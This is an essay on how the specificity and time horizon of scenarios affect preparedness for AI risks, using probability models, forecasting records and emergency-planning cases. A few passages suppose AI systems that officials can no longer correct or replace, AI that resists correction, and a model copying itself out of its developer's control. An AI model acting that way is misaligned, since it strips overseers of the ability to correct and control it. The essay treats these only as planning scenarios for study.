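# The tradeoff between scenario specificity and forecast horizon in AI risk planning

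## What specificity, horizon and preparedness mean

Scenario planning means describing ways that events could unfold and working out in advance what to do about them. Governments use it for floods, pandemics and power cuts. More recently, governments, AI companies and researchers have used it for harms that AI might cause, such as automated cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. Whoever writes a scenario has to choose its specificity and its forecast horizon. *Specificity* is how much detail it specifies about actors, events, quantities and dates. The *forecast horizon* is the time between writing the scenario and the events it describes. The two choices conflict in practice, because it is much easier to be detailed about next year than about 2041.

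Here are two invented scenarios, both written in December 2026.

> In June 2028 a criminal group uses AI agents, built on a freely downloadable model, to break into a maintenance firm that serves three English water companies. The agents shut down the control systems of the treatment works. About 1.2 million people have no safe tap water for nine days.

> By the early 2040s, AI systems do most of the administrative work of governments and large firms. Few people could still do that work without them, and the officials nominally in charge find that they can no longer correct or replace the systems when something goes wrong.

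A planner who takes the first scenario seriously can start preparing immediately. She can count the water tankers and work out how many more she would need to supply 1.2 million people. She can ask the three companies whether their staff could run the works by hand, settle who has the authority to declare an emergency, and rehearse the response. By July 2028 she will know whether the scenario happened. But she has only eighteen months, and every protective measure has a *lead time*, the time it takes to put in place once someone decides on it. If replacing the vulnerable control systems takes four years, she can't do it in time and will have to rely on tankers. If the agents attack card payments instead of water, the tankers won't help.

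The second scenario leaves her plenty of time. She could press for a law that makes essential services keep staff who can work without AI, or for research on how to correct AI systems that resist correction. But she cannot say how many staff are needed, in which services, or what would count as enough. Nobody will find out for fifteen years whether she was right to worry, so a finance minister looking for savings in 2027 will have a reason to oppose the spending.

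### Three meanings of "specific"

These two scenarios differ in so many ways that we can learn little from comparing them. Even the word "specific" covers three separate things: how detailed the content is, how precise the date is, and how many scenarios the planner considers.

A scenario can be detailed without having a date. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The scenario names no year or city, but an emergency planner can still do a lot with it. The only timeframe is in a separate estimate of likelihood, which covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for malicious acts. In the same guide's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill from a pathogen that has not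 yet been identified. Because it specifies the consequences but not the cause, it is more useful to a hospital manager planning bed numbers than to a laboratory choosing which vaccine to work on.

A scenario can also have a date but almost no content. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, cites three scenarios from Anton Korinek: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) in about twenty years, and artificial general intelligence in about five years. Reduced to those labels, the scenarios specify little besides timing.

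AI planners can also start a scenario from a condition instead of a date. A *capability-conditional scenario* begins when AI has a specified capability. For example, it might begin once a freely downloadable model can break into a water company's control network unaided, whether that happens in 2027 or 2032. This helps most when planners agree about what is coming but disagree about when. AI companies use a related idea, the *capability threshold*, which is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop.

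The number of scenarios is separate from how specific each one is, and a planner with fifty detailed scenarios covers more possible futures than a planner with one. But the number of possible scenarios grows quickly. Convergence Analysis counts them by treating each uncertain feature of the future as a variable with a few possible values. Two variables with three values each give nine scenarios, which a person can think through one at a time. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would still work as AI developed, used variables that allow 486 combinations, so they assessed the law against each variable separately. This hides interactions. For example, fast progress may be frightening if AI is hard to control and welcome if it is easy. Kilian and colleagues had fourteen variables and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each variable and used a computer to reduce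 the answers to four clusters, which they wrote up as stories. Four is a manageable number, but the clusters can be no more reliable than the expert forecasts behind them, and unreliable forecasts were the reason for turning to scenarios.

### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios, worst cases and threat models

Professional scenario writers disagree about what a scenario is. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about this back to Khakee's 1991 remark that few techniques in the study of the future had "given rise to so much confusion". One disagreement is over whether predictions count. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. This scheme includes predictions, although Kahn and Wiener, two early scenario writers, would have excluded them. The broad definition is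 more convenient for comparing methods. Under it, a *scenario* is any description of how events could unfold that someone uses for planning, with or without a probability.

Within that broad class, four kinds do different jobs. The water attack could appear as any of them.

| Kind | The water attack, written this way | Probability | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | "There is a 4% chance that an AI-assisted attack cuts off water to a million people in England before July 2028." | Always | Events given 4% turn out to happen far more or far less often than that |
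| Exploratory scenario | One of four stories about criminals, regulators and water companies as AI makes hacking cheaper | None | The set leaves out a future that planners should have considered |
| Reasonable worst-case scenario | 1.2 million people without water for nine days, but not the whole country for a year | Sometimes, as a separate estimate | Planners size their stocks to it and a plausible event overwhelms them |
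| Threat model | Who would attack, through which maintenance link, by what steps, and which of those steps the AI makes easier | Optional | The attacker uses a route that the analysts missed |

A single forecast is hard to score, because a 4% forecast of an attack may have been right even if the attack happens. People can instead check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but only with many forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

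Exploratory scenarios have no such test, by design. The Government Office for Science tells British officials in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that scenarios "are not predictions" and that no single one will come true, though parts of several probably will. In its standard method, planners cross two important and uncertain drivers of change to make a grid of four futures, then examine how a policy would fare in each. The Office recommends setting scenarios at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists the risk of scenarios being mistaken for forecasts among the method's limitations. Planners can connect scenarios to events through an *indicator*, an observable sign, agreed in advance, that one scenario is becoming more likely than another.

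The *reasonable worst-case scenario* is the UK government's term for the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Planners use it to decide how much to prepare, so it is meant to be worse than what they expect. It can still be given a likelihood, and the government puts its pandemic scenario at 5–25%.

A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what an AI system would contribute. Convergence Analysis uses the term more narrowly, only for routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. The water attack would not qualify under that definition.

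### Why being right is not the same as being ready

*Preparedness* means having the plans, people, equipment and authority that reduce harm when an event happens. People who used a scenario to plan can be prepared even if it was inaccurate, or unprepared even if it was accurate.

New York City's preparations for a biological attack may have helped it respond to a different emergency. Its emergency managers had scheduled a drill for 12 September 2001 at Pier 92 in Manhattan, to practise handing out medicine after such an attack. After the attack of 11 September, which was of another kind, the pier became the agency's temporary home. The New York City Office of Emergency Management (2002) gave this history when it finally held the drill in May 2002, with more than 600 volunteers as patients and a target of about 1,000 an hour. How much the September preparations helped is unclear from its announcement,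 so the case illustrates the idea but doesn't prove much. Still, a pier fitted out for one emergency has obvious uses in another, and city officials planned to study whether the same dispensing model would suit other large hazards.

In Somalia in 2011, by contrast, forecasters warned of famine for eleven months before the United Nations declared one in July. FEWS NET, in *When early warning is not enough* (2012), describes the warnings it issued with a UN-managed food security unit, including a specific famine warning in March. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, judge the warnings sufficient, timely and robust, and cite an estimate of 258,000 deaths. Aid did not scale up until the declaration. They attribute the delay to problems with all five things an aid agency needs before it can act on a warning: people on the ground, access to those in need, money, working capacity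 and legal protection. The World Food Programme had pulled out of the south and centre of the country in January 2010. Funding for the area halved between 2008 and 2011, as the United States tried to keep aid from the armed group al-Shabaab, and aid workers feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law.

Seal and Bailey put most of the blame on politics, and no amount of detail in a forecast would have returned the World Food Programme to the area. But they also mention donors' difficulty with probabilistic warnings and the lack of definite statements about how many people would die, so more specific warnings might have persuaded somebody to act.

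The UK government distinguishes an *acute risk*, a discrete event that needs an emergency response, from a *chronic risk*, a continuous, long-term challenge such as the evolving impact of AI. The water attack is an acute risk, and the scenario of the early 2040s is a chronic one. "Ready when the event comes" fits the chronic scenario badly, since there may be no particular day on which officials lose the ability to correct their systems. Being prepared would have to mean something like noticing the loss early, while they can still reverse it.

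### How to tell whether anyone is prepared

The natural test of preparedness is to wait for a real event and count the harm. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, came out in October 2019, shortly before Covid-19 provided such a test on a very large scale. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with Covid death rates in the major EU countries and the UK, and found that the result depended on the date. Early in the pandemic, higher-scoring countries tended to have more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths per head.

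Preparedness can look harmful partly because countries with good disease surveillance score higher on preparedness indices and also record more of their deaths, as Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) point out in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* They cite an analysis by Ledesma and colleagues that used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years), adjusted for age, and found that higher-scoring countries did better. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found the same in 59 countries for 2020 and 2021. But within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Advanced economies score higher and had fewer excess deaths, so the index may largely reflect development. Stoto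 and colleagues defend such indices as lists of gaps to fill. They argue that capacity is necessary but does little without political leadership and public trust, which the scores mostly fail to capture.

If the outcomes of a pandemic that killed millions are such ambiguous evidence of preparedness, outcomes will be of little use for judging preparedness for AI harms that have happened once or never.

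Agencies can use exercises to test their preparedness without waiting for a real emergency. These range from officials talking through a crisis at a table to crews physically evacuating a building. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, a 2008 paper for the US research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson explains that realistic exercises cost too much and disrupt too much, so agencies rehearse small pieces. Even a good exercise can therefore mislead, because an agency that can move 50 people on one bus has not shown that it can move 50,000. Results are also hard to compare because, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, many agencies keep them private for fear of criticism and few use common measures. An exercise also tests the scenario it rehearses, and inferring readiness for a different incident takes extra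 work. In *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, Jackson and McKay propose designing exercises around the points where a response could break down, partly to make that inference easier.

The third option is to count the written plans, trained staff and stocks in place. This takes little effort, but the result can be badly wrong. The RAND paper cites a check of 19 local health departments in the United States. All but one reported having a process for taking urgent calls at any hour, but when researchers tested them, only two consistently met the standard. Plans go out of date, trained people leave, and filters for breathing masks expire while the masks stay on the inventory.

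Jackson proposes estimating how *reliable* a response would be. The analyst writes down each step, asks what could stop it, and estimates how likely that is and how much it would matter. A plan to evacuate a building with one bus that has a 20% chance of breaking down is at best 80% reliable. With four buses, losing one removes a quarter of the capacity and causes some delay. The method makes sense for the water tankers, but it needs breakdown rates that nobody has for most new threats. *Measuring healthcare preparedness* describes the science of preparedness as still "in its infancy" after years of planning and billions of dollars.

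### Two simple answers

A common piece of advice to planners is to focus on specific scenarios in the near future. The best reason for it is that nobody can prepare in general. According to the RAND paper, planners must first name the damaging events, then decide what the response should achieve, then work out what that requires. Feeding a city and feeding one flooded housing estate require different preparations, and planners can't assess how prepared they are until they choose one.

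The opposite advice is to use broad scenarios and a long horizon, and the best reason is that decisions have effects for longer than forecasts stay reliable. The Government Office for Science notes that departments make choices that affect people for decades, while forecasting from past trends assumes that the world will stay much the same. A water company that buys a control system in 2027 may still be running it in 2041 and defending it against attackers no one can describe today.

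Planners often combine broad and specific preparation. *All-hazards planning* means preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. For example, backup generators are useful after a storm, a cyberattack or an equipment fault. The UK government says it plans this way because prediction is imperfect, but it builds that readiness partly through specific scenarios. Broad plans therefore need not be about the distant future, and they can be detailed about consequences while staying vague about causes.

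The evidence on which approach leaves people better prepared is uneven. Probability theory can show how much each added detail lowers a scenario's likelihood. Forecasting records provide the clearest numbers, including some on dated AI stories such as *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in 2025, but they measure accuracy rather than preparedness. Experiments can isolate how reading a scenario affects a person's judgement. Past emergencies provide the most direct evidence on preparedness, but there are few of them, and everyone who studies them knows how they ended. National risk registers and AI companies' threat models show what institutions have chosen, which is weaker evidence about what works. Methods that tie distant scenarios to near-term indicators are mostly too new in AI to have much of a track record.

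## What detail and distance cost in theory

Each detail a planner adds to a scenario is one more thing that can turn out differently. The invented water attack of 2028 has at least eight: the date, the criminal group, the downloadable model, the maintenance firm, the three water companies, the disabled control systems, the 1.2 million people and the nine days. Suppose each detail holds with probability *q*, given that the ones before it hold. A scenario with *k* details comes true in full with probability *q*ᵏ. If *q* is 0.9, eight details give 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. So a writer who is 90% confident of each detail should still expect the scenario to be wrong somewhere, although readers often find more detailed scenarios more believable.

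The value of *q* falls as the horizon lengthens. The philosopher Toby Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* compares advanced AI arriving in 2028 with its arrival in 2035. In 2028 the US president, the leading AI companies and the main technologies would probably be much the same as now. By 2035 a crash might have wiped out today's leading companies, China might be making its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. If *q* drops to 0.7 over that period, the chance that eight details are all right is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. A planner who wants roughly even odds of being right can include only two details, since 0.7² is 0.49.

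Adding detail can still be worthwhile, because a plan made for one situation usually works better in that situation. At *q* = 0.9, a plan that depends on two details applies 1.9 times as often as one that depends on eight, so the eight-detail plan is the better choice if it does at least 1.9 times as much good when it applies. At *q* = 0.7, it has to do 8.5 times as much good. Matching a vaccine to the exact virus might improve a plan that much, but making a list of telephone numbers more precise would not.

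These values of *q* are illustrative, and the true rate of decline has to be measured. Distant forecasts can still be useful despite the decline. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses a model in which a planner combines a forecast with her prior belief. The forecast gets a weight of V/(V + N), where V is the variance of her prior belief and N is the variance of the forecast's error, which grows with the horizon. The forecast gets half the weight when N equals V, but only a tenth when N is nine times V, so she then relies mostly on her prior belief. In data from eight trials of development programmes, such as cash grants, the error grew only gradually over horizons of one to twenty years. But those were statistical forecasts of things like income, which are probably easier to predict than who will attack which company.

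### Adding lead time

A scenario also has to leave time to act on it. Suppose an AI company is worried that a foreign government will steal the weights of its best model, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. The company is considering three measures. Writing a response playbook, which lists who disconnects which machines and whom to call, takes about a month. Hiring and training staff to spot intruders takes about a year. Building a secured data centre takes about four years. Here are four scenarios the company might use, again with illustrative numbers.

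| Scenario | Horizon | Details | Chance that all hold | Measures it leaves time for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A named group bribes a particular contractor to copy a particular model | 6 months | 8 at *q* = 0.9 | 0.43 | Playbook |
| A foreign government gets in by bribing someone at a supplier | 2 years | 4 at *q* = 0.8 | 0.41 | Playbook, staff |
| A capable government tries to steal the best model | 5 years | 2 at *q* = 0.7 | 0.49 | All three |
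| The named group and the bribed contractor, five years from now | 5 years | 8 at *q* = 0.7 | 0.06 | All three |

The six-month scenario is the most useful for the playbook, because a playbook consists of details. The two-year scenario suits the training, because staff need to know whether to expect bribery or hacking, but not which contractor will take the bribe. Only the five-year scenarios leave time for the data centre, and the broad one is enough, since guards and an isolated network work against almost any thief. The detailed five-year scenario leaves time for everything, but it is 94% likely to be wrong in at least one detail. The company also gains little from the extra detail, because it can wait until 2031 to write that year's playbook.

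So in this example, slow measures are based on broad scenarios and quick measures on detailed ones, and there is little conflict between them. It is harder to plan for measures that take years and also depend on details, such as a vaccine that has to match a particular pathogen. The planner can choose one version and risk being wrong, pay for several, or spend money to make the measure faster to put in place.

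The model so far treats lead time as a strict cut-off, but nobody knows the date of the event. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. (By *transformative AI* he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress.) Similarly, if there is a 40% chance that thieves come before the data centre is finished, the building keeps 60% of its value and may still be the best thing to buy. Its expected benefit is the chance that the details it depends on hold, multiplied by the chance that the event comes after it is ready and by the harm it then prevents.

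### Where the model is too simple

A planner rarely needs a whole scenario to come true. The water tankers help if about 1.2 million people in the right part of England lose their supply for about nine days. They help whether the attackers are criminals or soldiers, and whether they got in through a maintenance firm or a stolen password. The plan depends on only three details, so at *q* = 0.7 the chance that they all hold is 0.34, compared with 0.06 for all eight. The other five do no harm if the plan doesn't depend on them, and they may be useful in a drill, where somebody has to play the attacker.

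A plan can also help when its scenario is only partly right. Tankers bought for 1.2 million people are still useful if 800,000 lose their water. Suppose a plan works if at least six of the eight details hold. If the details are independent and *q* = 0.7, the chance of that is 0.55, nearly ten times the chance of a perfect match.

Details are also correlated, which changes the result. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI makes hacking easy and each of the eight details has a 0.9 chance of holding. In the other, defenders keep up and each has a 0.5 chance. A planner who looks at any detail separately will still give it 0.7, but multiplying those eight probabilities would understate the chance that the whole scenario holds.

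| Eight details | All eight hold | Six or more hold | Three or fewer hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, 0.9 each | 0.43 | 0.96 | Under 0.001 |
| Independent, 0.7 each | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Correlated, 0.7 each on average | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Correlation makes a perfect match nearly four times as likely, but it also makes a mostly wrong scenario three times as likely, because one false assumption makes many details wrong. A planner can write more plausible scenarios by combining details that go together, but she has to get the connections right. Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of 26 uncertain features of AI's future and how they influence one another. Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile, since the diagram takes a lot of work to get right and probably cannot capture such complex and unprecedented dynamics.

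### Acting early or waiting

Scenarios may become more accurate as events approach, but planners who wait may find it harder to act on them. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, made the classic argument against waiting. Genus and Stirling quote its central claim in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

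Collingridge's example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Later the problems were obvious, but so many other technologies had come to depend on the car that changing it meant changing them as well. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a political obstacle too, as groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and resist control. The model above treats lead time as fixed, but if Collingridge is right, lead times grow while the planner waits, so waiting leaves her less time to act while increasing the time she needs.

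He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. According to Genus and Stirling, his signs of an inflexible technology included long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The secured data centre arguably has all four, so the measure that most needs an early decision is also the most expensive to correct. This is a reason to look for smaller or more adaptable versions.

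Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that planners can't tell how much of it to buy without some prediction of what might go wrong. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution. Someone who knew nothing about the future might as well choose at random, but planners usually know something. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Croy concludes that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development should be easy to correct. This seems right, and it means even a planner who relies on flexibility needs at least a rough scenario.

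The same problem arises for people deciding when to work on risks that could end humanity or ruin its future. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* calls the argument for waiting "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its shape and how best to tackle it. A researcher might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord finds it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In the *q*ᵏ model, a plan keeps about a tenth of its value when it depends on six or seven details at *q* = 0.7.

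But Ord also gives four reasons to start early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. Skills last, so it makes sense to acquire them at the start of a career. Some work multiplies, so an hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some projects have stages that have to happen in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. This last reason, which he calls "serial depth", is the closest to lead time and the one he was least sure of, because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

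He advised starting with money, skills, influence and supporters, and leaving most specialist work until later. These resources are valuable because they depend on very few details of the scenario. If planners prepare for the wrong risk, a trained researcher can change subject, but a finished study is hard to reuse.

However, the schedule depended on a forecast. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, which left at least a decade for groundwork. In March 2026 his median for transformative AI was 2038, but his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away. With a range that wide, anyone who does the groundwork first can't be confident of having time for the specialist work afterwards. Ord now wants governments to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would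 justify, since they are least prepared for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk give it too much weight and neglect projects that take five years or more.

### Plans that work tolerably in many futures

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators for essays describing life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmissions, and another thought three hours would count as a long day's work. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the essays to argue that a varied set of predictions may contain something close to the truth, but that nobody can tell in advance which one it is. They conclude that planners should stop trying to choose the right scenario and look for plans that do reasonably well across a very large number of scenarios.

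Their method, *robust decision making*, uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios that fit what people already know. Analysts propose a plan, and the computer searches for scenarios in which the plan fails. The analysts then revise the plan and test it again. No scenario has to match the real future exactly, as long as one comes close enough to expose the plan's weaknesses, so the low value of *q*ᵏ for each scenario matters much less.

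A robust plan can differ from the best plan for the most likely future. Suppose, for example, that attackers will hit either the water supply or card payments. Water tankers prevent 80 units of harm in a water attack and none in a payments attack. Emergency stocks of cash do the reverse. A general response team prevents 50 units in either case. A plan's *regret* in a given attack is how much less harm it prevents than the best plan for that attack. The tankers and the cash each have a worst-case regret of 80, while the team has a worst-case regret of 30, so the team is the robust choice. The team also has the highest expected benefit unless the planner is more than 62.5% sure which target the attackers will choose.

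That threshold is often more useful than a forecast, because a planner who doesn't know the probability may still know that she is less than 62.5% sure. Lempert and colleagues similarly suggest asking how different the probabilities in any analysis would have to be to change its conclusion.

Minimising regret can also lead planners to choose badly. If a water attack is 95% likely, the tankers prevent 76 units of harm on average, but a planner who looks only at worst-case regret will still choose the team. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists a related mistake, which is choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact. Robust decision making does not require such an extreme rule, since it asks for reasonable performance over a wide range of futures. But "reasonable" and "wide" need definitions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) compares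 several ways of making the rule precise, drawing on decision theory and voting theory.

The method also needs a model that connects actions to outcomes. Lempert and colleagues tested it on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, where such models exist. They found that no fixed strategy was robust. A strategy that changed in response to new information did better, though it too had a worst case. For a risk like losing control of AI systems, it's hard to see which model an analyst could trust enough to run a million times.

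*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority keep a library of scenarios, and that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file plans for them in advance. Each plan would say what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. One situation that Mengesha thinks current company policies miss is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps, such as two organisations each waiting for the other to act. This needs no simulation, and the authority could use detailed scenarios without believing that any of them was likely. It is still only a proposal, and filing a plan costs less than keeping the staff and equipment to carry it out.

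### Assuming that the world stays as it is

Holden Karnofsky, then a grant-maker, suggested in 2022 that people could think more concretely about transformative AI by assuming it arrives in a world much like today's. He called this *nearcasting*, after the election "nowcasts" that estimate who would win if people voted today. In his own nearcast, the leaders of an imaginary company called Magma have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They train it with the methods of the time, roughly by rewarding a model when people approve of what it has done. Magma can also delay a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor overtaking it. Given these assumptions, one can ask what Magma should do with the extra months.

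Nearcasting keeps *q* high by making one large assumption. If the assumption has a 0.3 chance of holding, and each of eight further details then has a 0.9 chance, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.3 × 0.43, or about 0.13. That is about twice the probability of eight details at *q* = 0.7, but much less than the 0.43 a reader may be inclined to give the story. Karnofsky himself expected reality to differ from his nearcast. If the world has hardly changed and transformative AI is a year away, the transition must be extremely sudden.

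His best argument for nearcasting is that if transformative AI comes soon, people will have little time to work out what to do, so thinking done in advance is worth more. He also hoped that repeating the exercise every few years would show which recommendations hold up as the world changes. But a nearcast alone cannot justify a measure that takes longer than the short period the nearcast assumes, so a planner who used nothing else would never start a data centre that takes four years to build.

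### Replacing the date with a condition

A capability-conditional scenario leaves out the date, which is often the least certain detail. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term and 13% for the one after. On this forecast, even the most likely four-year window is probably wrong. If a scenario includes that window and seven other details, each at *q* = 0.9, its probability is about 0.17. Without the window, it is 0.48, assuming the capability arrives at all.

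The improvement is real for quick measures. The AI company can write its playbook for when a model passes some test of hacking ability, and the playbook will be about equally useful whenever that happens. It will need some revision because other details change with time. By 2032, for example, the company may have different suppliers, and defenders will have better AI too.

Slow measures still need a date. The secured data centre has to be under construction four years before the capability appears, so the company must forecast when that will be. A condition can replace a date only if the measure takes less time to carry out than the warning the condition gives.

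It may also be hard to tell when the condition has been met. Ord compares advanced AI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below and sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside it, but once they are in thin mist they may disagree about whether they have reached it. Companies could similarly disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, just when the answer determines who has to act. Mengesha cites experiments with climate change games in which players pay to avoid a catastrophe. When players were uncertain where the threshold for catastrophe lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. A precise test would help, but it is another detail that can turn out to be the wrong one.

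The company could instead tie the data centre to a weaker capability that it expects to appear four years before the dangerous one. But that expectation is itself a four-year forecast of how fast AI will improve, and if progress is faster than the company expects, the data centre will be late.

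## How forecast accuracy changes with horizon

Measuring how quickly *q* falls as the horizon lengthens requires collecting dated forecasts, waiting for the dates to pass and checking what happened. Few people have done this for forecasts more than a year or two ahead, and hardly anyone has done it well for those more than ten years ahead.

### Scoring a forecast

Most researchers measure forecast accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

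Another measure, the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), shows only how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. It is the share of all possible pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the event that happened. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% to attacks on four water companies, and attackers hit the first and third. Her Brier scores are 0.01, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.01, which average about 0.22. There are four ways to pair a company that was attacked with one that wasn't, and she gave the attacked company the higher probability in three of them, so her AUC is 0.75. If she had halved all her probabilities, her AUC would be the same, but her average Brier score would be about 0.28, worse than the 0.25 she would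 get by saying 50% every time. The AUC is enough for a planner who only wants to know which company to protect first, but one deciding how much to spend also needs the probabilities to be about right.

Brier scores also depend on how often the events happen. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time will average 0.09 without knowing which events are more likely. A low score for rare events is therefore evidence of skill only if it is lower than that baseline.

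### The first year

The best-known data on short horizons come from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Most of its forecasts were for one to six months ahead. Luke Muehlhauser reproduced an unpublished chart of its results in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants had an AUC of roughly 0.5, which is no better than chance. The "superforecasters", the project's name for its most accurate participants, did much better than chance at that point, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before questions closed, both groups were nearly always right.

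Muehlhauser notes that these results are compatible with superforecasters losing accuracy fairly slowly beyond a year. But the chart does not extend past a year, and a flat line over eight months is weak evidence about accuracy over the next ten years.

Tetlock wrote that in his earlier studies of expert political judgement, accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people sometimes cite as if experts were useless at that distance. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller difference than he had assumed between forecasts of one or two years and those of mostly three to five years.

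### Why older forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn more by grading forecasts from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but ran into several obstacles, including vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check against measurements. But other forecasters wrote in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and whether they were right depends on what counts as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The internet roughly fits that description, but when it began to fit depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

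Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Older forecasts also rarely included probabilities, so a forecaster who was right half the time may have been well calibrated or wildly overconfident. The forecasts seldom had a simple baseline for comparison, so their successes may only mean that the forecasters chose easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies went back to check the results, which gave the forecasters little reason to be careful. Studies that did compare methods were rarely designed to show why one method did better. Old forecasts may also differ in kind from the ones an organisation needs today.

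Forecasts tend to get vaguer as the horizon lengthens, because people often have to forecast technologies that nobody has properly defined yet. Graders discard the forecasts they can't interpret, so the remaining record shows how accurate specific long-range forecasts were but includes almost nothing about broad ones. A planner choosing between a broad scenario and a detailed one for 2041 therefore can't use this record to compare the two directly.

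### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked some questions in 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully grade until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how well 13 forecasters from 1988 and 34 from 1997 predicted outcomes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

In both 1988 and 1997, the forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. They chose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and spent about a minute on each country. Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists because they had worked or published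 on the subject. Nine counted as border specialists in 1997.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always giving the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
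| Borders: always giving the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

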